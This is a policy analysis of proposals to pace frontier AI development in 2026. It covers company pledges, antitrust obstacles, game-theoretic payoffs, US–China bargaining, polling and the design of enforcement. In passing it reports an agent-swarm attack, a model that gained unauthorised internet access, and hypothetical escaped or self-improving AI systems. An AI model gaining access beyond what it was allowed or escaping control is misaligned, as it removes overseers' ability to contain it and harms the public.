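In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were doing more of the work of building their successors. The second was the Hugging Face attack. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He thought it was a mistake to treat the attack as one company's failure, since Anthropic and others had had similar, less severe incidents.

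Amodei uses "pacing" to mean giving companies enough time to make their models safe and outside evaluators enough time to confirm it, while training and technical progress continue. He thinks the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense because models then were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones. Researchers can learn much more from current models, and he believes even an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk.

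The plan has three steps, which companies and governments could take in any order:

| Step | Who has to act | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators work inside each frontier company | Each company by itself | Anthropic and OpenAI have arrangements |
| Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on unchecked progress | The companies, with government support | No binding agreement or antitrust exemption |
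| Democracies seek agreements with authoritarian states | Governments | A US–China hotline for reporting incidents |

Anthropic committed only to the first step. This was the easiest of the three for a company to take alone, because evaluators with inside access can report on a race without slowing it. The second step would limit speed, and Amodei made it depend on the other companies and on governments, since some forms of coordination might be illegal.

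Two rivals replied within days. *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026) reports that Altman agreed "that we need to pace the frontier" and promised to admit evaluators on similar terms. Elon Musk, who founded xAI, posted "Dario is right". *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026) reports that Altman also told employees OpenAI was considering slower development.

### Support, promises and behaviour

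These statements are weak evidence of what the companies would do. The two-laboratory game is an assurance game when there is a shared loss of 3 if either laboratory races. In that game, a laboratory that plans to race gets 5 if its rival works safely and 0 if its rival also races. It would publish the same essay as a sincere laboratory, because both gain by persuading the rival to hold back.

A conditional promise is more informative, but its condition may be hard to meet. Suppose five developers each promise to slow down if the other four verifiably do, and each of those four is independently 80 percent likely to comply. The chance that all four comply is only 41 percent. The developers would also have to agree on who counts as a frontier developer and what counts as slowing down. If the list included Chinese companies, a refusal by one of them could release all the Californian companies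 from their promises.

Actual changes in behaviour were mostly short. Besides the pause in July, OpenAI announced on 18 August a two-week halt to some of its reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), Axios reported that month. From 20 September to 1 October it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models because one of them had gained limited internet access, according to the company's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). The August and September pauses total about 25 days. Even if OpenAI had stopped all its work on those days, it would have lost about 7 percent of a year, whereas Amodei wanted to gain a year or two.

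OpenAI also kept selling during the second of those pauses. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that OpenAI launched many products at its developer conference on 29 September, including a new personal assistant. The company had delayed its Astra model earlier that month to strengthen the safeguards, but by October people were using GPT-6 Astra to crack centuries-old ciphers, AFP reported.

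Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November. According to the company's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the model matched or beat human professionals on 41.3 percent of the real freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index, compared with about 21 percent for GPT-6 Astra. This result gives no sign of a slowdown, though one benchmark can't establish the pace of a whole industry.

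Some changes lasted longer. OpenAI resumed frontier training without live internet access and introduced a formal review before models move from research to wider use. It kept its promise to admit evaluators in November. These measures could make an accident less likely, even if nobody develops AI more slowly. They also fit the view that racing was still the best response to racing, because each pause followed a failure inside OpenAI, and OpenAI did not wait for a rival to reciprocate.

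### Why a joint slowdown can look like a cartel

The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. The classic violation is an agreement to produce less so that everybody can charge more. If the leading AI companies agreed to release better models more slowly, their customers would wait longer and might pay more for the old ones. Companies are generally free to slow down, even at the same time, if each decides independently. But a company needs an agreement with its competitors before it can safely hold back, and that agreement creates the legal danger.

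Good intentions are a poor defence in an antitrust case. America's National Society of Professional Engineers once barred its members from competing on price, arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this argument in 1978 because antitrust law is based on the premise that competition is good, and exceptions are up to Congress. Courts have reason to be suspicious, since competitors can also agree to hold back safety improvements. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of conspiring to delay pollution-control equipment, and they settled the case.

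Even a public offer to slow down if others do carries some antitrust risk. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a company that invites a rival to collude, even if the rival never replies. In 2006 it charged Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupons, over remarks on a conference call with stock analysts. Valassis was trying to raise prices, so a safety pledge is different, but a careful lawyer would still notice the similarity.

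An antitrust suit followed on 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay. A plaintiff who wins such a case can collect three times its damages, so even a suit with a small chance of success can make a company cautious. Antitrust law can therefore penalize laboratories for restraint. In the two-laboratory game with a shared loss of 5, each laboratory gets 6 if both hold back and 3 if it races while the other holds back. If keeping to an agreement brought an expected legal cost of more than 3, racing would become the best reply even to a rival that held back.

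The companies asked both Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The administration called the request "moat-digging", business slang for building barriers against competitors. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported in September that some senators had tried to put an exemption into the annual defence bill.

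An antitrust exemption would remove the legal risk of making an agreement but wouldn't give anyone a reason to keep it. It could still help indirectly, by allowing the laboratories to penalise cheating. Courts generally won't enforce a contract that breaks antitrust law, so at present the laboratories can't rely on one that includes such penalties. If the exemption made these contracts valid, each laboratory in the original two-laboratory game could deposit more than 2 with a third party and forfeit the deposit if it raced. This would deter racing in the same way as the regulator's fine, provided that the third party could tell who was racing.

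Companies have ways to act without an exemption. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the companies' request for one a ruse and propose a structure for safety talks under existing law. In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked contributors to *AI & Antitrust* (2026) whether current law could recognise genuine, narrow safety cooperation. It probably allows companies to share test methods or warnings about a security flaw. An agreement on how fast to improve the product is much closer to what the law forbids. Companies may, however, lobby together for a law that slows all of them, and obeying such a law is not a conspiracy.

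### Would a slowdown protect the companies already ahead?

Critics say the leaders want to freeze the race while they are winning it. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was ahead of OpenAI and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei wrote his essay. Karpf's newsletter *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) adds that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the sale. Amodei's essay lends the criticism some support, since it promises time for safety "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI".

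The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* makes a related charge of regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules to suit itself. It compares Amodei's proposals to drug companies designing an approval process so expensive that makers of cheap generic drugs can't enter the market. Its main concern is open models, which anyone can download and run. Amodei wants the federal government to be able to block frontier models that fail independent safety tests, and developers that give their models away may struggle to pay for the tests.

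Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC, questioned the companies' sincerity because they wanted both more regulation and an antitrust exemption, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. The two requests are consistent, since a public rule and a private agreement are both ways to reach mutual restraint, but a private agreement lets the companies choose the pace. With an exemption and no rule, they could slow down just enough to save money on training and claim they did it for safety.

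Sincere and cynical laboratories would both prefer mutual restraint to mutual racing, so their motives matter less than the design of the slowdown. Requiring every developer to spend $50 million a year on tests would burden small companies most, since that is 0.1 percent of revenue for a company with sales of $50 billion and half the revenue of one with $100 million. A limit on only the most capable models would help smaller companies catch up while it held back the leaders. In Fudenberg and Koh's model of pacing, a leader has to wait for its follower, and refuses if it is too far ahead.

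Amodei's later proposals only partly fit the charge that he wants regulation to protect his own company. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him arguing that states should be free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and that companies that obey the new rules should still pay for harm they carelessly cause. An incumbent seeking only protection would more likely ask for one weak national standard and immunity from lawsuits. But Amodei also supports three bills on chip exports that would hold back Chinese competitors.

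A slowdown could make the world safer and also make its sponsors richer, so the critics' best argument is about who should decide. That objection is strong, but most of it would disappear if a public body were willing to set the limit, apply it only to the most dangerous models and keep prices out of the discussion.

### What governments did

President Trump hosted Xi Jinping on a state visit in September. Amodei (2026) notes with approval in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the White House took steps to establish a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents and encouraged further cooperation. A hotline could stop one government from mistaking the other's accident for an attack, but it doesn't limit what either country builds.

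On 29 September OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The one-page accord calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary, and Trump called it "morally binding". Basu summarises it as telling the companies to press ahead and police themselves. Amodei signed but told reporters it was only "a start". David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility.

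The accord brought most of the leading American developers into one agreement with government backing, which is the hardest part of many coordination problems. But it doesn't limit how fast they can develop AI, and it imposes no fines. Karpf had objected similarly to Amodei's comparison between outside evaluators and bank supervisors, arguing that banks listen to supervisors because the government can punish banks that don't, while a volunteer inside an AI company has no such power to rely on.

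Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November. It promises outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic signed, and Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 the same day. The United States and China, the two governments a slowdown would most need, did not sign. Neither did Google and Meta, two of the companies it would most need.

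On 23 November, Al Jazeera reported, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop within a year a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight. That would be quick for the United Nations, but it may still be too late for the danger Amodei described in September, which he thought could arrive between March and September 2027.

Amodei's second essay, published in November, moved from voluntary steps to law. It proposes legislation that would require risk assessments, testing, audits, and evaluators inside companies. The legislation would also set a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors without people in control. The essay's fifth principle is pacing the frontier as a whole. Amodei rejects stopping or pausing AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states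 might then build powerful AI first and because he believes companies can build it safely.

These were still proposals when Mowshowitz reviewed them on 2 December. He supports Amodei's positions on state law and liability, but he thinks Anthropic's idea of good practice falls far short of what superintelligence would require. He also objects that Anthropic pulls its rivals into a faster race while trying to set them a good example. Amodei acknowledges that being ahead speeds up the whole field.

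### Which payoffs changed?

The incidents embarrassed OpenAI, interrupted its training and brought calls for regulation from Congress, so companies came to expect that an accident would hurt them more. This gave each company more reason to secure its own systems, but not as much reason to slow down overall, because a laboratory can avoid another Hugging Face attack by disconnecting its training from the internet and then continue at nearly the same speed.

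Amodei also describes how a company can be rewarded for being careful. When recruits chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asked them to tell the companies they had turned down, and those companies then became more interested in the practice. This changes the payoffs if skilled researchers are scarce. The incentive works best for practices that other companies can easily copy, such as publishing a risk report. Nobody has shown that easier recruitment outweighs the gain from racing.

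The financial stakes of the race grew on 19 November, when Anthropic sold shares to the public and, according to the Associated Press, ended the day worth roughly $1.75 trillion. If cutting corners raised its chance of keeping that value by one percentage point, the expected gain would be $17.5 billion. Altman said that OpenAI would delay its own share sale until it could "make confident safety decisions", which is a costlier signal than praising an essay. But Basu reports that OpenAI was also seeking at least $30 billion from private investors.

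There was no new fine for racing to offset that gain, and the suit and the refused exemption made joint restraint look riskier than it had in the spring. The biggest improvement was in information. The companies have publicly said they would like to slow down together, and outsiders can now see some of what happens inside two of them. This could eventually be enough if the companies are playing an assurance game, but nobody can tell from the year's statements whether they are.

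A company that slowed down alone in December would therefore still have faced the problem Anthropic described in February, with more money at stake. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which lets its directors weigh the public interest against profit, so its new shareholders can't simply insist on speed. They can still sell their shares if a rival overtakes it.

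## The political conditions for changing incentives worldwide

A laboratory in Hangzhou would still be free to race even if Congress passed every law that Amodei has proposed. A worldwide rule has to bind every actor that can do the dangerous work, as well as companies and countries that can't do it yet. It also has to outlast the governments that agree to it. A 20-year agreement between the United States and China would span five American presidential elections. If each election had a 10 percent chance of producing a president who withdrew, the agreement would have only a 59 percent chance of surviving all five. The United States joined the nuclear deal with Iran in 2015 and left it in 2018, after one change of president.

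### More actors, more breaches

Suppose that N actors can do the dangerous work, and that each has a probability p of breaking the rule in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of them breaks it is

1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

With p at 1 percent, the number of actors makes a large difference:

| Actors | Chance of a breach in one year | Chance of a breach in ten years |
|---|---|---|
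| 2 | 2% | 18% |
| 5 | 5% | 39% |
| 24 | 21% | 91% |
| 100 | 63% | Over 99.9% |

For a hundred actors to be as safe as five, each could have only a 1 in 2,000 chance of breaking the rule each year. Enforcement can provide some of this safety. If inspectors stopped nine in ten breaches before they became dangerous, the yearly chance of a dangerous breach among a hundred actors would fall from 63 to about 10 percent. Real breaches would not be independent, because one actor's cheating gives the others a reason to cheat. For the same yearly chance of a breach per actor, this dependence makes years with a breach rarer but worse, since a single breach is more likely to bring down the whole agreement.

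The world is probably near the third row now. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026), a student prize essay, counts perhaps two dozen organisations at the frontier in the United States and China, compared with the 50,000 exporters that American trade policy failed to control in 2019. It argues that a rule negotiated today would bind the frontier organisations, but one negotiated in five years might not.

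Falling costs are the main reason to expect more actors. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen 13-fold a year. The rate is about 75-fold a year when a level of performance is new and slows to 4.7-fold two years later. These figures are for running models, not developing them. If the cost of developing a dangerous system fell only threefold a year, a project that costs $10 billion today would cost about $41 million in five years. At 13-fold a year, it would cost about $59 million in two years. If AI agents come to do most AI research, running costs may also matter more than development costs, because a secret project would then consist largely of running models.

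Latecomers may not need to develop their own models. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, the best open models that run on a single consumer graphics chip trail the frontier by a year or less. Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, thinks this threat is smaller than it looks because frontier models get cheaper too. His argument is sound for competition between companies, and cheaper frontier models may help defenders who use them, but they don't make it easier to enforce a rule that has to keep everyone below a fixed level of danger.

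### Breaking the rule with good intentions

An actor may break the rule because it sincerely thinks the danger is small. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, show that this becomes a serious problem even if everybody wants what is best for the world. They imagine twenty nations that could each cool the planet by spraying particles into the air. Nineteen decide against it, but the twentieth expects more good than harm and goes ahead.

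In their model, a project has a true value, and each actor estimates it with a random error. If the true value is −1 and the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, each actor has a 16 percent chance of wrongly thinking the project worthwhile. The chance that at least one does is about 50 percent with four actors, 58 percent with five and 98 percent with two dozen. The project goes ahead if the most optimistic actor thinks it worthwhile, and that actor's estimate is likely to be higher when there are more actors.

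A majority vote among five actors would cut the chance of a mistake from 58 to 3 percent. Actors who can't communicate could instead each demand a larger expected benefit before going ahead. National laws can stop a company from acting on its own optimism, but Bostrom and colleagues point out that this moves the problem from companies to nations, because the most optimistic nation will then have the most permissive law.

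The curse can also block the agreement. If a good treaty needs all five intended members to sign, and each has a 16 percent chance of misjudging it as harmful, there is a 58 percent chance that at least one refuses. Requiring fewer signatures makes the treaty easier to start but leaves more actors outside it.

The forum post *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* defends people who act without general consent. Bostrom and colleagues accept that history has many good examples, such as Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War even though most people with access to them presumably disapproved. An agreement on AI would depend on people like Ellsberg to report secret projects. But someone about to build a system that nobody could switch off has a much stronger reason to defer to others.

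### Leaders have to bargain at home too

The two-state models in this report mostly treat each state as one player. Robert Putnam's theory of two-level games drops that assumption. *Diplomacy and domestic politics* (Putnam, 1988) describes a leader who faces foreign governments at one table and legislators, industries and voters at another, and who needs a deal acceptable at both.

His main example is the Bonn economic summit of 1978. The German chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, agreed to stimulate his economy, Japan promised to aim for 7 percent growth, and President Carter promised to free American oil prices. In each country, a powerful minority already wanted the policy that foreigners were demanding. Schmidt privately favoured the stimulus and let other countries push him into it. American officials invited their foreign counterparts to press them harder on oil.

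A country's win-set, in Putnam's term, is the set of agreements it would ratify. Suppose the United States and China are bargaining over how many months of its AI lead the United States keeps. If a majority of the Senate would accept four months or more, and China would accept nine months or less, they could agree on anything from four to nine months. But treaties need two-thirds of the Senate, and winning over the extra senators might raise the minimum to seven. American negotiators would then get a better deal, because they could truthfully say that the Senate would reject anything less. If the minimum rose to ten, there would be no deal.

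A small win-set also makes a country less reliable, because its government may be unable to deliver what it promised. Putnam calls this involuntary defection, to distinguish it from choosing to cheat. The threat of a renewed race can deter cheating, but it can't give a government the Senate votes it lacks.

A president could avoid the two-thirds vote by making the agreement on executive authority, as with Iran, but the next president could then cancel it just as easily. Even ratification protects an agreement only to a limited extent, since the United States withdrew from a ratified missile treaty with Russia in 2019. Limits written into ordinary domestic law might last longer, because a law is hard to repeal for the same reasons it is hard to pass.

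Each side's demands may have supporters in the other country. Many American AI researchers would support a Chinese demand for slower development, while a Chinese demand for chips would appeal to American chipmakers. China Focus lists Intel, Broadcom, Qualcomm and Marvell among those that have earned more in China than in the United States. A deal that combined the two demands could attract both groups, but it would also face opposition from those who want to stay ahead of China in AI and those who don't want to arm it.

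### What could Beijing ratify?

Ratification doesn't require democracy. Putnam notes that the Japanese military had a special role in ratifying the London Naval Treaty of 1930. In China, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress formally ratifies treaties, but Communist Party leaders make the decision, and they have to weigh the interests of the armed forces, ministries, local governments and companies. Outsiders see little of this bargaining, so any estimate of China's win-set is uncertain.

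Official Chinese statements suggest a reason for restraint on AI, but also a limit to it. In April 2025, Xi Jinping warned a Politburo study session of unprecedented risks from AI and called for self-reliance in developing it, according to Xinhua. At the September 2026 summit, he said that AI should remain "always under human control", according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). China Focus argues that self-sufficiency in advanced technology has become central to the party's legitimacy. Chinese leaders would therefore find it very hard to accept a deal that made China depend on American chips or models, however dangerous they thought AI was.

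A limit on frontier AI development might fit Chinese policy better than a limit on AI use. The State Council's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 set a target of more than 70 percent adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2027, and more than 90 percent by 2030. China could pursue those targets with existing models and cheaper successors. But its armed forces might still object, and a government that expected frontier AI to determine which country becomes the leading power would not be satisfied with widespread use.

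### Worry is common, but few people vote on it

American opinion is less of an obstacle than the politics of the past year might suggest. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) describes a survey of 2,140 adults in late September by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC. Sixty-four percent thought AI was developing too fast, including 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans, while 8 percent thought it was developing too slowly. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten gave high priority to keeping AI under human control, compared with roughly half or slightly fewer for competing with China.

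In Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73 percent of respondents were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, and 86 percent supported independent safety standards for AI companies. They worried even more about people using AI to harm others, but a government can reduce such misuse without slowing research, by controlling who has access to a model. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not to stop it.

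It is easy to tell a pollster that AI is worrying, but most voters who are worried care more about other issues. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) presents a survey of 3,008 registered voters in which 27 percent thought human extinction from AI was likely, but only 6 percent of all voters ranked AI among their two most important issues. About 93 percent of those who thought extinction was likely did not rank AI in their top two. The survey ended in early June, before the summer's security incidents, so the issue may matter more to voters now.

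Suppose that 6 percent of voters care strongly about AI, that four-fifths of them want a slowdown and the rest oppose it, and that a tenth of these voters would change their vote over the issue. A candidate who supported a slowdown would gain about 0.4 percentage points. That could decide a very close election, but a legislator might easily lose as much to advertising. Before the November midterm elections, AI investors and executives, including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, spent tens of millions of dollars helping candidates friendly to the industry and lobbying for light regulation, according to The Star's *More than half of US says AI likely to harm them* (2026).

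Data centres have moved more people to act. The Star reports that 65 percent of Americans oppose building one in their own community, mainly because of electricity costs, water use and noise. This gives politicians a reason to challenge the industry, but blocking a data centre in Ohio slows only the companies that wanted to build there and gives foreign rivals no reason to slow down.

Party divisions could also make a slowdown short-lived. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals concerned about AI ending humanity rose from 42 percent in 2023 to 61 percent, while the share of conservatives stayed at about 45 percent. If only one party supported a slowdown, a foreign government would have good reason to doubt that the slowdown would survive the next election. So far, neither party has a clear advantage on the issue. Labow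 reports that 39 percent of adults trusted neither party to handle AI well, more than trusted either one.

American worry alone wouldn't persuade a rival government. Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI* places Americans among the most pessimistic about AI, and people in Asia tend to be more excited about it. For restraint to be each state's best reply, both states' leaders need to fear the same disaster, and each needs to know that the other fears it. President Trump, however, currently says that "whoever wins with AI wins".

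### A disaster could open the way, or speed up the race

Crises sometimes make agreements possible. Within ten months of the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed on a hotline and signed a ban on nuclear tests everywhere except underground. Both governments had seen how close they had come to war, and each knew that the other had seen it. A public disaster can therefore make racing less attractive to each side and also give each side grounds to believe that the other will hold back.

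A crisis can slow a race or speed it up, depending on what people think it revealed. When the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in 1957, the United States concluded that it was behind and spent more on missiles and space. If an escaped American AI system shut down Chinese hospitals, the Chinese government might see a danger to both countries, or it might conclude that it had been attacked and needed a better weapon of its own.

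Governments that wanted to use a future AI crisis would also need draft limits and tested inspection methods before it happened. Diplomats had been negotiating over nuclear tests since 1958, so they did not have to invent a treaty in the months after the Cuban missile crisis. But waiting for a crisis is a poor plan. The summer's security incidents were too small to produce a speed limit, and an incident large enough to produce one might be the disaster the limit was supposed to prevent.

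### Who would pay for a slowdown?

The cost of slowing down grows with the money already invested. Amazon, Meta, Google and Microsoft planned to spend a combined $650 billion, according to Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). That is about 2 percent of annual American output. A slowdown that delayed the return on that money by a year would cost the companies about $65 billion, at a 10 percent cost of capital.

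The effect on the wider economy is smaller than the spending suggests. Jason Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, estimated that building data centres had raised American output by only about 0.3 percent, because most of the money went on imports. Including the effect of the stock market boom, the estimate was about 0.6 percent. A country could absorb a loss of that size, but a president might not want to, since people would lose jobs and savings before the next election and voters would never see the disaster that had been prevented.

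During a delay, developers could keep selling their current models, and might sell them for longer, but chipmakers, construction firms and developers trying to catch up would have more to lose. Paying every company for each month of delay would give the most to those that had raced hardest and encourage others to start racing. Help for workers and contracts for safety research would be easier to defend.

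Compensation can also keep skilled people from helping a holdout. In 1994, the United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia opened a centre in Moscow that paid former Soviet weapons scientists to do civilian research, so they would have less reason to sell their knowledge abroad. A similar scheme for AI researchers would be far more expensive, because they earn so much more, but it would still cost little compared with $650 billion.

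### Enforcement that a rival could accept as fair

Two rules can both treat countries equally and still favour different sides. Rhodium Group expects the United States to have about six times as much computing power as Chinese firms in 2027 under current policy. If both sides halved their use, that ratio would stay the same, but if both accepted the same ceiling, the United States would lose its whole advantage. Washington would call the equal percentage cut fair and Beijing would prefer the shared ceiling for the same reason, so negotiators would probably have to agree on a rule between the two or compensate one side in another way.

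Punishing cheating by cutting off chips would raise the same problem, because it would threaten one side more than the other. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, summarises research showing that disruption to the chip supply would hurt China more than the United States. Smuggling would also weaken the punishment. Stewart cites trade data suggesting that smugglers moved about $3 billion of chips to China through Malaysia.

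The United States met a similar objection in 1946, when it proposed an international authority to control all dangerous nuclear work. Members would have had no veto over punishments, and the United States would have kept its bombs until the system was working. The Soviet Union refused. It would have had to admit inspectors and give up its own programme first, while relying on an organisation in which the United States had more allies.

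China Focus suggests starting with shared measurements. Engineers from both countries already meet in an international committee on AI standards, and they could agree on how to test whether a model can improve itself, help design weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks on its own. Aviation regulators made flying safer in roughly this way. Agreed tests would remove one source of dispute, but the governments would still have to decide who runs the tests and what happens to a country that fails.

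### Safer but not slower

Some experts doubt that the United States and China will slow down at all and would rather work on what both might accept now. Marina Zhang and Yuejin Du argue in *The US and China cannot slow the AI race* (University of Technology Sydney, 2026) that the United States has an interest in cooperating on safety even if it neither trusts China nor slows down. Both countries would benefit from containing an AI cyberattack before it spread through shared software and supply chains. Gewirtz and Sheehan also think, in *How to Make the U.S.-China AI Race Less Dangerous* (2026), that the two countries aren't ready to slow down but have plenty to discuss.

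The great advantage of this position is that each side can gain without giving up its lead, but laboratories still have reasons not to report failures. Zhang and Du note that a laboratory that reports a failure makes everyone safer but bears the burden itself, and may show attackers where it is vulnerable. Laboratories would need protection or a legal duty before they reported reliably. If the main danger comes from building systems too powerful for anyone to control, warning each other about accidents leaves most of that danger in place.

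In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) put institutional reform first. They consider AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think changes in people and organisations will set the pace of its effects. They take the automation of AI research seriously without assuming it will lead to superintelligence. In their view, the most neglected defence is resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand and recover from harm.

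A state can become more resilient without anyone's permission. Securing hospitals against cyberattack or detecting new diseases early is worthwhile whatever other countries do, and it protects against actors that no treaty would bind. This argument is strong when there are a hundred actors and frequent breaches, but much weaker for a superintelligence that could overcome any defence people prepared.

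Resilience can also make laboratories more likely to race. In the two-laboratory game with a shared loss of 3, a laboratory gets 6 if both work safely and 5 if it races alone, so restraint can last. If better defences halved the loss to 1.5, a laboratory would get 6.5 by racing alone, and racing would become the dominant choice. Both laboratories would then race and get 1.5 each, which is more than the 0 they would have got if both had raced before, but far less than 6. Resilience is still worth having, particularly if no agreement is likely, but governments can't assume that it makes an agreement easier.

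### The danger of an enforcer strong enough to succeed

An institution able to stop anyone in the world from building a dangerous AI system would have enormous power. It could use inspections to spy on companies, or call a political opponent's project unsafe. If it controlled the only advanced AI systems still running, other countries might be unable to resist it. The economist Bryan Caplan warned in *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008) that a world government could make tyranny permanent, because no free countries would remain to compete with it or offer an example.

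Falling costs make this objection stronger over time. Inspectors can watch a few hundred buildings while dangerous work needs 100,000 chips, but they would have to watch nearly everyone if it needed only a desktop computer. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom (2019) considered the extreme case, a world where everyone wears a device that constantly monitors them. He presented this as something survival might require if a single person could destroy civilisation, while acknowledging the risk of oppression.

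Suppose worldwide enforcement cut the yearly chance of an AI catastrophe from 1 percent to 0.2 percent but added a 0.3 percent yearly chance of lasting tyranny. The enforcement would be worthwhile only if the tyranny were less than about 2.7 times as bad as the catastrophe. Nobody knows these probabilities, and people who fear concentrated power would choose very different ones. But an uncontrolled race also risks tyranny, because its winner could become too powerful to resist.

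The design of the institution can reduce the danger. Its inspectors could watch large computing sites without reading private messages, and rival governments could each hold part of the authority needed to shut a site down. An expiry date on the institution's powers would force members to renew them openly. But each of these protections makes enforcement weaker or slower. A veto for China and the United States would keep either from using the institution against the other, but it would also let either protect its own secret project.
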